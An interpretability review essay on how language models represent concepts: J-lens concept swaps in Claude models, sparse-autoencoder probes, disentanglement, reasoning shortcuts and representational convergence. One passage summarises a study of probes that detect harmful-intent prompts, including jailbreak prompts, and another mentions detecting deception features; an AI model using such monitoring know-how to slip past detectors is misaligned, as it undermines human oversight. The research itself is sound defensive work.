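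Making this swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6 on the question about the animal that spins webs. Across 50 two-hop questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Merely damaging the model would rarely produce that particular answer, so these rates are strong evidence that the models use the unspoken step.

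The result could still be misleading if the "spider" direction already contained some of "8". "France" and "Paris" might also share a general French direction, letting the model combine "French" with "capital" without first identifying the country. In either case, swapping the unspoken step and swapping the answer should work at about the same depth in the network. Instead, swaps of the unspoken step took effect a median of about 17% earlier, as we would expect if the model computes the answer from that step.

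Other tasks gave similar results:

- Asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "night", Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the second with "fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The intervention therefore affected a word that comes before the rhyme.
- In a game with two options, the model had to repeat its last choice if the outcome had made it happy and switch if it had made it sad. Exchanging the directions for repeating and switching reversed its choice in both cases.
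- For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list in that order in successive layers of Opus 4.5. A separate intervention experiment found that the numbers mattered at the same depths.

### A small part with most of the effect

These swaps do not show that the J-space has a special role, because a direction outside it might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a vector for each unspoken concept without using the J-lens. For China, for instance, they averaged the activations for prompts that imply China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each vector into its J-space part, which held about 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. They then repeated the swap on 90 two-hop questions:

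| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The last row explains most of the 28%. When the researchers changed the remainder, later layers apparently wrote the new concept into the J-space, and the model answered from there. When the researchers blocked this route, changing the remainder had little effect. On these questions, the J-space part therefore affected the answers more than the remainder did, even though it explains less of the variance.

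The comparison is somewhat biased because the J-lens selects directions that strongly affect the output, which probably have high capacity in Shafran and Geva's terms. But high capacity alone would change answers in many ways, whereas these swaps produced the particular answer the new concept implied.

### One swap for many questions

A concept should also support more than one inference. Gurnee and colleagues used the same intervention to replace "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. This is close to what Evans's generality constraint requires, since one representation combines with several ideas. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

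Results were more mixed in the full test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps for each question. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%), but a double-strength swap goes well beyond exchanging the two concepts. In the spider example, it would turn 5 units of spider and 1 of ant into −3 and 9. *J-Space* reasonably treats the result as meaningful evidence of reuse, but not of perfect control.

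The swap failed most often for concepts that were only weakly present along their J-lens direction beforehand. It worked best for countries, which were strongly present, and worst for number words, which were weakly present. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens may find their directions inaccurately. An inaccurate direction matters more for an intervention than for reading, because the swap also adds the error to the activation.

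### Tasks that ignore the swap

Some tasks depend on a concept without using its J-lens direction. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages without naming their language. For a Spanish passage, they replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one at the tokens of the accompanying question. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

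"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence there would not have shown which tasks used it. The swap left the passage itself unchanged, so the model could have continued in Spanish by drawing directly on that text. The two kinds of task therefore differ at least in where the model gets the information, even though both depend on the language.

A second experiment concerned line width in text. When the model had to report the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared in the J-lens, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it only had to continue the text and break the lines at the right width, no numbers appeared and the swap made no difference. It still broke the lines correctly, so it must have represented the width in some form. A list of active J-lens directions therefore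 leaves out some of what the model uses.

The researchers also ablated the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. Under the heaviest ablation, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were essentially unaffected. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own output.

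Anthropic's summary states that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without the J-space. That claim is too broad, because the model still coped well with written maths. *J-Space* adds that stronger ablation can make the text less coherent, so some of the losses may come from general damage to the model. The targeted swaps are better evidence, because each one is expected to produce a specific new answer.

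Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that bypass the J-space automatic and tasks that depend on it flexible. They suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, but this would make it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. The distinction would explain more if researchers could predict which tasks need the J-space before testing them, but Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot yet do this in general.

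### Where sparse-autoencoder features fit

The J-lens's success does not extend to SAE features in general. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the SAE features they examined had directions aligned with the J-space, and that most of the others represented low-level syntax and bookkeeping. Such features can help a model write fluent text, but they are unlikely to represent the unspoken steps in these questions.

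In some middle layers, however, the next layer amplified the 1% of SAE features best aligned with J-lens directions more strongly than it amplified the J-lens directions themselves. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that those features may be closer to the representations the model uses. An SAE might therefore contain the right units among thousands of others, but finding them would require measuring their effects. Swapping the aligned features on the same two-hop questions would test this.

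Another advantage of SAE features is that they need not correspond to a single token. The J-lens has no direction for "photosynthesis" and shows only the fragment "phot". The unspoken step in all 50 two-hop questions was a single-token word, so the success rates of 54% to 70% apply to the cases that suit the J-lens best. In a separate test with words of up to four tokens, the J-lens became much worse at both reading and swapping as the words grew longer.

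To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens. They had Claude write passages that stop just before a given word would appear, averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages, and adjusted the averages to make different words easier to tell apart. Using this lens to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Reading and swapping worked about equally well for words of every length tested. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too soon, in early layers, probably because it also learns from what the model is about to say.

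Neither lens shows how concepts are related. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not specify that the spider has eight legs, just as features for Anna, Ben and admiring do not specify who admires whom. The model may represent such relations in a form that a list of words cannot capture.

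## Whether features carry over to new data and tasks

A feature that a network uses to answer one set of questions may be of little help with other tasks or data. It can also pass one of the following three tests and fail the others. Consider an SAE feature that responds to the phrase "living room". The first test is whether a classifier that uses this feature can learn to find mentions of living rooms from fewer labelled sentences, perhaps ten instead of a thousand. The second is whether the classifier still works under distribution shift, such as a change from English to French text. The third is whether it works on new combinations, such as a living room on a spacecraft, even if its training texts never mentioned the two together.

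### Learning from few examples

If a representation keeps an object's colour separate from its size and position, a task that depends only on colour should be easier to learn. Locatello and colleagues found no clear evidence of this when the task was classifying single factors. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) did find the benefit on a harder task, modelled on the visual puzzles in IQ tests.

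Each puzzle was a grid of nine images with the last one missing, and a network had to choose the missing image from six options. One to three factors stayed constant within each row. For example, the objects might all be red in the first row and all blue in the second. The network had to infer from the two complete rows that colour was the relevant factor, then pick an image that matched the colour of the third row.

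Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 autoencoders without labels, which separated the factors to different degrees, and then trained 3,600 reasoning networks on their representations. Networks given better-separated factors needed fewer puzzles to learn. Most of the autoencoders reconstructed the images well, so the difference probably came from how they arranged the information rather than how much of it they kept. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on one of the two image sets, using autoencoders trained with a little extra information about the factors. The benefit again appeared only when the reasoning networks had trained on few puzzles, apparently because a network can separate the factors itself with more training.

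Researchers similarly hope that, in language models, a classifier built on a few SAE features will need fewer labels than a probe on the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two answers and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with methods that used the raw activations: logistic regression (the usual linear probe), regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

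The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the other methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, which are examples held back from training, and scored it on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the candidates. When training data were plentiful, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. With 2 to 1,024 training examples, adding them made no meaningful difference on average. They also didn't help when one answer was much rarer than the other.

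Adding candidates raises the chance of picking one that did well on the validation data by luck, which puts the SAE probes at a disadvantage. But the SAE probes also did worse on average than logistic regression in direct comparisons, including when the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.

One SAE feature was more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled examples in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, probably because the SAE had learned the feature without seeing the labels. The feature often disagreed with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences turned out to be mislabelled. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample. Logistic regression could also pick out mislabelled sentences, though, so finding them didn't require an SAE.

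An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value across all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried the Anthropic approach, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%, but this fell to 8.7% once the competing probes could also use all the tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

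### Surviving distribution shift

SAE probes also generally did worse than logistic regression on shifted data. Kantamneni and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on eight tasks and tested them on altered versions, for instance in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

The "living room" feature carried over poorly to French because it tracked an English phrase, although a label such as "mentions of living rooms" suggests something broader. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. They also tried dropping features whose labels seemed irrelevant to the task,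 which raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for a safety task, detecting prompts from users who want to do something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. Others looked harmful but were not, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The 3,850 prompts in the shifted test came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

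A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on the shifted ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 SAE features fit the training set but did worse on the shifted prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE left out information. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions and on the original activations. The probes trained on reconstructions performed worse by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on shifted ones. A reconstruction can therefore seem good enough for a task when tested on familiar data but perform worse when the data change.

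This result and other negative ones led the team to give SAE research a lower priority. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test whether SAEs find the right concepts, because even with a perfect SAE, a classifier that depends on a few concepts might generalise no better than one that uses the whole activation. Smith and colleagues accept that harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, and they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform the linear probe. The objection is a good reason not to draw conclusions about the model's concepts from this result, but it doesn't strengthen the practical case for SAEs, because the probe still detects harmful prompts better.

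### Handling new combinations

A classifier can be accurate on ordinary test data and still fail on new combinations of features. De Santis and colleagues' image classifier, which learns its concepts without concept labels, came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks on seven datasets, but those tests did not withhold any combinations. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) withheld some combinations of shape and size from training and then tested whether classifiers could identify them. The classifiers often did no better than random guessing on these combinations, although they were accurate on unseen images chosen at random.

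In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested whether well-separated factors solve this problem, as researchers had hoped. They found that such factors help with interpretability and speed up learning on some tasks, but are "not sufficient" for harder kinds of generalisation. In their conference slides of the same title (2021), they add that models with separated factors did no better in these tests than models with mixed ones. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) points out that this study and a similar one used only variational autoencoders and represented each factor with a single number. It proposes using a vector for each factor instead.

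Part of the difficulty is that factors interact. Turning a square by 90 degrees leaves it looking the same, but turning a heart does not, so a network can't learn everything about rotation from squares. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), models can separate the factors well and still fail when the factors interact in this way. The paper builds on representations that record which role each item plays. In a tensor product representation, every item and every role has its own vector, and the representation is a sum of their products:

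B = a r₁ᵀ + b r₂ᵀ

Let the vectors a and b stand for Anna and Ben, and r₁ and r₂ for the roles of admirer and admired. If the role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, then Br₁ = a, so a query for the admirer returns Anna. Swapping the roles changes B but not Anna's vector, so B records who admires whom, which a list of active features does not. *TPR-Attention* uses such structures for objects. A query for something yellow finds a yellow triangle, and a further query for its shape returns "triangle". The format makes recombination possible, but a network still has to learn to put the right content in each role.

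Superposition causes a different problem, because a probe that is perfect on its training data can fail on a new combination of concepts. Suppose three concepts, A, B and C, have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and a probe must detect whether A has a strength above 0.5. The training data contain A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. A linear score can rise by 1 for each unit of A, fall by 1 for each unit of C and not change with B. (Such a score exists because the three directions add up to zero, and so do 1, −1 and 0.) In training, the score equals A's strength when A is present and is never positive when A is absent, so a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes. But if A has strength 0.8 and C has strength 0.6, the score is 0.2 and the probe misses A. A sparse code with the right three directions recovers 0.8 and 0.6 exactly, since no other pair of these directions can produce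 the same point with positive strengths.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on synthetic data with known concepts, withholding some combinations of them. With up to 500 concepts, classical sparse coding was 0.92 accurate on the new combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

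The SAE's dictionary was the main obstacle. The researchers kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with the classical algorithm, but this did not close the gap. With the true dictionary, the algorithm reached about 0.97 even with 10,000 concepts, so the problem is solvable in principle. However, classical methods also failed to learn a good dictionary once there were thousands of concepts. Korznikov and colleagues found equally poor dictionaries on other synthetic data, where three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

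In real language models, the true concepts are unknown. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy averaged 95.79% for classical sparse coding, 95.62% for a linear probe and 94.63% for an SAE. These tasks do not withhold combinations of concepts from training, and the researchers know of no public benchmark that does so for concepts in natural language. The results therefore leave open whether SAE features fail on new combinations in language models, as they did on synthetic data.

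### Finding patterns that nobody specified

SAE features are more useful when researchers don't know which concept they are looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the negative results concern known concepts, such as harmful intent, that a researcher wants to detect. A linear probe suits this task because it is trained on labelled examples and has access to the whole activation. But researchers can't use it to discover a concept they haven't thought to label.

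One of their examples is a method for finding out why some news headlines attract more readers than others. The method trains an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selects the features that predict engagement, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis about what readers respond to. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including prompting a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

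Researchers have used the same approach to compare models and study training data. In one comparison, SAE features showed that the larger of two OLMo 2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Researchers also used features to study data on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and found that people often preferred the toxic ones.

A flawed feature can still be useful here, because it only has to suggest the hypothesis. Peng and colleagues note that researchers can label the data for the concept directly and check whether the pattern holds. The "living room" feature misses French text, but a person who reads its label can search for mentions of living rooms in any language. The check needs fresh data, because some features will predict engagement by chance.

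SAE features can also help find flaws in datasets. A DeepMind team found that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of intent. The team corrected this before running the main comparison, so the linear probes also benefited from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI text, where the AI text more often ended in a full stop. They could also find it by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens and looking at where it responded most strongly, so SAE features may mainly make such flaws more convenient to find.

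Marks sees more promise in removing a misleading pattern that researchers already know about but have no labelled data to isolate. For example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender, and a researcher can switch off the features that seem to represent it. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words worked well here, so the example is weak evidence that SAEs are needed.

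### Reasoning shortcuts

A system can perform perfectly on a task and still have the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this problem in systems that combine a neural network with fixed rules. The network turns an input into concepts, and the rules turn the concepts into an answer. Training often checks only the answer, so the network can learn wrong concepts that still lead to the right answers. This is called a reasoning shortcut.

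Suppose a system sees images of two handwritten digits and must give their sum. It has a rule for addition but must learn which digit each image shows. Its training examples are 2 + 4 = 6, 3 + 5 = 8, 2 + 5 = 7 and 3 + 4 = 7. If it reads all images of the same digit alike, each of these three readings gives the right answer every time:

| Digit in the image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
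| Swapped reading | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Merged reading | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

For 2 + 5, for example, the swapped reading gives 4 + 3 and the merged reading gives 3 + 4. More generally, the system can add any amount t to its readings of 2 and 3, as long as it subtracts t from its readings of 4 and 5. Seven whole-number values of t keep every reading between 0 and 9, but only t = 0 gives the correct readings.

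The error shows up when the task changes from addition to multiplication, because the swapped reading turns 2 × 5 into 4 × 3 and gives 12 instead of 10. It would also show up in a new combination such as 2 + 3, where the swapped reading gives 9 instead of 5.

Several changes to the training would prevent the error. Adding the example 2 + 2 = 4 would force the system to read 2 correctly, and the other three digits would then follow from the original sums. A single labelled image of a 2 would do the same. Training on products as well as sums would also work, since only the correct readings fit both.

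Requiring the system to reconstruct each image from its reading helps less, because this can keep concepts distinct without matching them to the right things. It rules out the merged reading, since reading both 2 and 4 as "3" loses the information needed to redraw the right digit. But it doesn't rule out the swapped reading, because the system can learn to draw a 2 whenever it has read "4".

It helps to test a feature on several kinds of question, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they replaced France with China, because a wrong interpretation of the feature is less likely to fit all the answers than to fit just one.

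Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a shortcut could be dangerous. A self-driving car learns to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Because the correct action is the same in both cases, the car can drive correctly in training even if its "red light" concept also responds to pedestrians. A new rule then allows the car to proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. If the car registers a pedestrian only as a red light, it will drive on despite the pedestrian.

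Marconato and colleagues say that changing the system's architecture is not enough to avoid such shortcuts, and that finding effective remedies that don't require costly labelling is an open problem. Shortcuts can also undermine formal safety checks. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is active, but the proof doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the car has registered as a red light.

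## What transfer between networks requires

A researcher who finds a useful feature in one network may want to use it in another. For example, a feature that detects deception in a small model might save the work of searching for one in a larger model. This kind of transfer has four requirements:

1. Both networks draw the distinction that the feature stands for.
2. A simple enough map links their activations.
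3. Something fixes which point in one network goes with which point in the other.
4. The feature plays the same part in the second network as in the first.

A feature cannot transfer to a network that doesn't represent the distinction the feature depends on. Suppose one network stores both coordinates of each corner of the rectangle, while another stores only the horizontal coordinate. The second network doesn't separate top from bottom, so no map can move a feature for "top" into it.

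The map has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the feature itself. For example, if a network stores two binary digits separately, a flexible map from its activations could compute whether the digits differ, which would make the network seem to have a feature for this. An affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds an offset, cannot compute this. If an affine map succeeds, the network has done most of the computation.

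To fit a map between two networks, researchers usually give both the same texts, so that each text supplies a pair of matching activations. Without such pairs, they have to match points using only the shape of the data, which may not be enough. For example, a square with corners at (±1, ±1) fits onto an identical copy in eight ways, through four rotations, each with or without a reflection. All eight preserve every distance, so the corners alone don't determine which match is correct. Adding a point at (2, 0) to both squares leaves two possible matches, because swapping top and bottom doesn't move that point. Adding a point at (2, 1) instead leaves only one, because that point lies on none of the square's lines of symmetry.

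Finally, a probe might read the transferred feature perfectly even if the second network doesn't use it. If a "spider" feature plays the same role in both networks, replacing it with the "ant" feature should change both networks' answers about how many legs the animal has.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Different networks may well draw many of the same distinctions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are two kinds of shadow, and networks trained on either would arrive at similar models of the world that casts them.

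One way to measure convergence is to give two networks the same samples and list each sample's k nearest neighbours in each network. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over the samples. The calculation needs no map between the networks, because each list depends only on distances within one of them.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a broad range of tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the matching captions. Better language models resembled the vision models more closely and also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But the similarity between the two kinds of model reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave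 open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks' representations converge. A network that has to solve more tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which further narrows the choice.

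They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. It concerns networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity such a network assigns to two observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose lightning and thunder each occur in 5% of time windows, and both occur in 4%. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in only 0.25%, so the ratio is 16. In the idealised world the ratio is 16 for the pictures and 16 for the words, so a network trained on either arrives at the same similarity.

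Captions that use "bird" for both robins and crows break the assumption, because they omit a distinction that the pictures contain. Huh and colleagues accept this limit, noting that words cannot fully convey a total eclipse and a picture can hardly convey a belief in free speech. When they gave the language models more detailed captions, the match with vision models improved, as expected from the argument.

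Several later papers question the hypothesis itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the assumption of one observation per event, and argues that representations cannot converge to a statistical model of reality because such a model is not a representation. Huh and colleagues could reply that networks converge on similarities that encode those statistics, which their argument shows for the idealised case. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about the endpoint of convergence, and that measured similarity depends on the test data as well as on the models. Huh and colleagues themselves raise a social explanation. Researchers often try to imitate human performance and choose designs that suit the available hardware, so networks could resemble one another even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

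*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic worry that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation. Researchers can partly test this by measuring how similar unrelated networks look.

### How size inflates similarity

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes this to the networks' width and depth.

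Width is the number of dimensions in an activation. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard similarity measure, depends on the covariances between every dimension of one network and every dimension of the other. In a finite sample, these covariances are not exactly zero even when the networks are unrelated. For n samples and networks with d₁ and d₂ dimensions, each scaled to variance 1 and uncorrelated with the rest, the expected sum of their squares is

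d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

CKA divides this sum by a measure of how much each network's dimensions vary. If two unrelated networks each have d dimensions, their expected score on n samples of random data is about d/(n + d), or roughly d/n when d is much smaller than n. Two such networks with 1,024 dimensions would score about 0.5 on 1,024 samples. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance score but does not eliminate it.

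The neighbour score suffers much less. Its chance level is

k / (n − 1)

which doesn't depend on width. With the 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions and the ten neighbours that Gröger and colleagues used, following the original protocol, chance is about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is therefore well above chance, although it means that the networks share fewer than two of every ten neighbours.

Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The more layer pairs they try, the higher the best one will be by luck. If M is the number of pairs, and chance scores have mean μ and a spread of about σ, the expected maximum is at most

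μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 24 layers give 576. The square root rises by about 13%, so the inflation is gradual, but it favours deeper networks. Deeper networks are usually wider as well.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the samples in one network, so that each picture had the wrong caption, and recalculated the score many times. They then found a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed at most 5% of the time. For a measure whose maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

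max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

where s is the original score. If τ is 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and a score of 0.45 becomes 0. When the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, the shuffled score must also be the best of the same pairs. Correcting each pair separately and then picking the highest leaves some of the inflation in place.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well a rotation lines up two sets of points, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Video models showed a similar pattern. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which samples are neighbours, but not on their overall geometry, which they call the Aristotelian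 Representation Hypothesis. Some of the global trend may still be real, because the correlations for CKA and Procrustes distance stayed above zero after calibration.

### Shared neighbours without shared distances

Samples can have the same nearest neighbours in two networks even when the distances between them differ. For example, one network might place four samples on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and another might place them at 0, 1, 10 and 100. Each sample has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. But no affine map takes the first set of positions to the second, because an affine map of the line that fixes 0 and 1 fixes every other point too. Shared neighbours are therefore good evidence that two networks make similar distinctions, but they do not guarantee a simple map between the networks' representations.

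Gröger and colleagues found no agreement about distances, even those between nearby samples. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the global measures failed because they were global or because they compared distances. It uses a global measure that ignores distances, the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the samples. Both lines in the example have the same tree, which links each sample to the next.

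Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the share of tree links that the two models had in common was above chance for every pair after calibration, and it generally rose with the models' capability. It also had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour score. You et al. therefore reject the view that networks agree only locally. They argue that networks agree on which samples are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those samples are.

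They tested this by giving each shared link a weight that depends on its length in the two networks, D₁ and D₂, after putting both networks on a common scale:

weight = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

Here τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the threshold above. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. At these three tolerances, the neighbour score kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its unweighted value, and the tree score kept 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%.

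Some decline is inevitable because a stricter tolerance lowers the weight of any difference. By a rough calculation, we would expect these percentages if the two lengths of a shared link typically differed by 15 to 20%, a moderate disagreement. The rise in similarity with capability also flattened as the tolerance became stricter, which is more informative than the decline itself. At the strictest setting, 0.0001, local agreement was still above chance for 89.7% of pairs and global agreement for 40.2%, so scale also matters somewhat.

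The tree partly reflects local structure, because it always links each sample to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Two networks that gave every sample the same nearest neighbour but were otherwise unrelated would still share at least half their tree links. This may explain much of the correlation of 0.968. The study gives good evidence that comparing distances is what weakens the agreement, but weaker evidence that networks converge on a global scale.

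### Why networks might share concepts

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer a theoretical reason to expect shared concepts. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses. The answer is that hers must be what they call a natural latent, which meets two conditions:

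- Mediation: given the variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the variable, and so does X₂ alone.

Suppose a box contains either a red or a blue card. Two people look at the card, and each tosses a coin. X₁ is the first person's report of the colour and their own toss, and X₂ is the second person's. Either report reveals the colour, so colour is redundant. If you already know the colour, the first report gives you no further information about the second, so colour is also a mediator.

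Bob might use a variable with extra information, such as the colour together with the first coin toss. But his variable must account for everything the reports have in common, including the colour, so he can always work out the colour from it. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since both are mediators. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both choices, each report must determine her variable by itself.

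The result holds approximately when the conditions do. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂ bits, then knowing Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Suppose each report names the right colour only 90% of the time and the errors are independent. One report then leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the colour. The bound is 0.94 bits, which is almost useless because there was only 1 bit of uncertainty about the colour to begin with.

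Grouping many observations helps, as Wentworth and Lorell illustrate with two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Each batch is nearly enough to tell which side came up more often in the other, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, which makes the bound about 0.12 bits. Their physical example is a gas at equilibrium, where the temperature can be determined from any reasonably large region, and distant regions are almost independent once the temperature is known.

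They suggest that networks will often converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what two observations share, so storing it makes good use of a network's limited capacity. It can also be recovered from several sources, which makes it useful when an input is missing or misleading.

The guarantee is narrower than this suggestion because a natural latent may not exist, even approximately. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions and divide the world into the same two observations. Two of the special-purpose systems that Huh and colleagues give as examples, a network that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane, have no obvious observations in common. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the broader hypothesis that a wide variety of systems will converge on the same summaries of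 the world.

The conclusion can also be true without Bob having the concept in any interesting sense. If Bob stores the first report, Alice's variable is a function of his, but he has not separated the colour from the coin toss. In other cases, the function could be extremely complicated. Natural latents therefore give a reason to expect the information to be present in both networks. Experiments are needed to determine whether a simple map can find it and whether the second network uses it.

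### Moving features with an affine map

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested affine maps between small and large models of the same family. They gave both models the same text and trained two maps together, one to predict the large model's activations from the small model's and one to do the reverse. They also added a penalty for when one map failed to undo the other.

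They then ran one model up to a middle layer and mapped its activation into the other model, which finished the computation. This table compares the resulting prediction loss with the losses of the original models. The percentages are relative to the original loss of the model that finishes.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small to large | Large to small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
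| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
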